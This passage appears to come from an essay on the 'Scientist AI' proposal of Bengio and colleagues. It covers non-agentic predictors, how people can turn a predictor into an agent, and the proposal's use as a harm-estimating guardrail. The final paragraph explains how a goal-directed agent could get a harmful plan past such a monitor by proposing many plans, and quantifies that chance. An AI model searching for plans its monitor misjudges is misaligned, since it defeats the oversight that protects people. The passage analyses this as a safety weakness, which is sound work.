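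When the world changed, such a system would revise its theories as new data arrived. It could also suggest experiments, such as the test that would best distinguish two theories about why the freeze-dryer keeps stopping. But it would have no preference about whether anyone ran the test, so people would have to decide what was worth investigating. Hegelich and colleagues regard a language model's dependence on its prompt as a basic defect because the model has no direction of its own, while Bengio and colleagues think a similar dependence makes their design safe.

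The hardest problem for the proposal is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. Someone could ask which action is most likely to produce a good dinner, use the answer to control a robot's motors, and repeat the question every second. The combined machine would pursue the goal of making a good dinner, even though the predictor had no goals. Companies have strong reasons to build such machines because families want robots that cook for them.

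Bengio and colleagues anticipate this and suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if it was too high. But the agent would still have its own goals and might search for plans that the guardrail misjudged. If the guardrail missed one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors were independent, an agent that proposed 1,000 harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.
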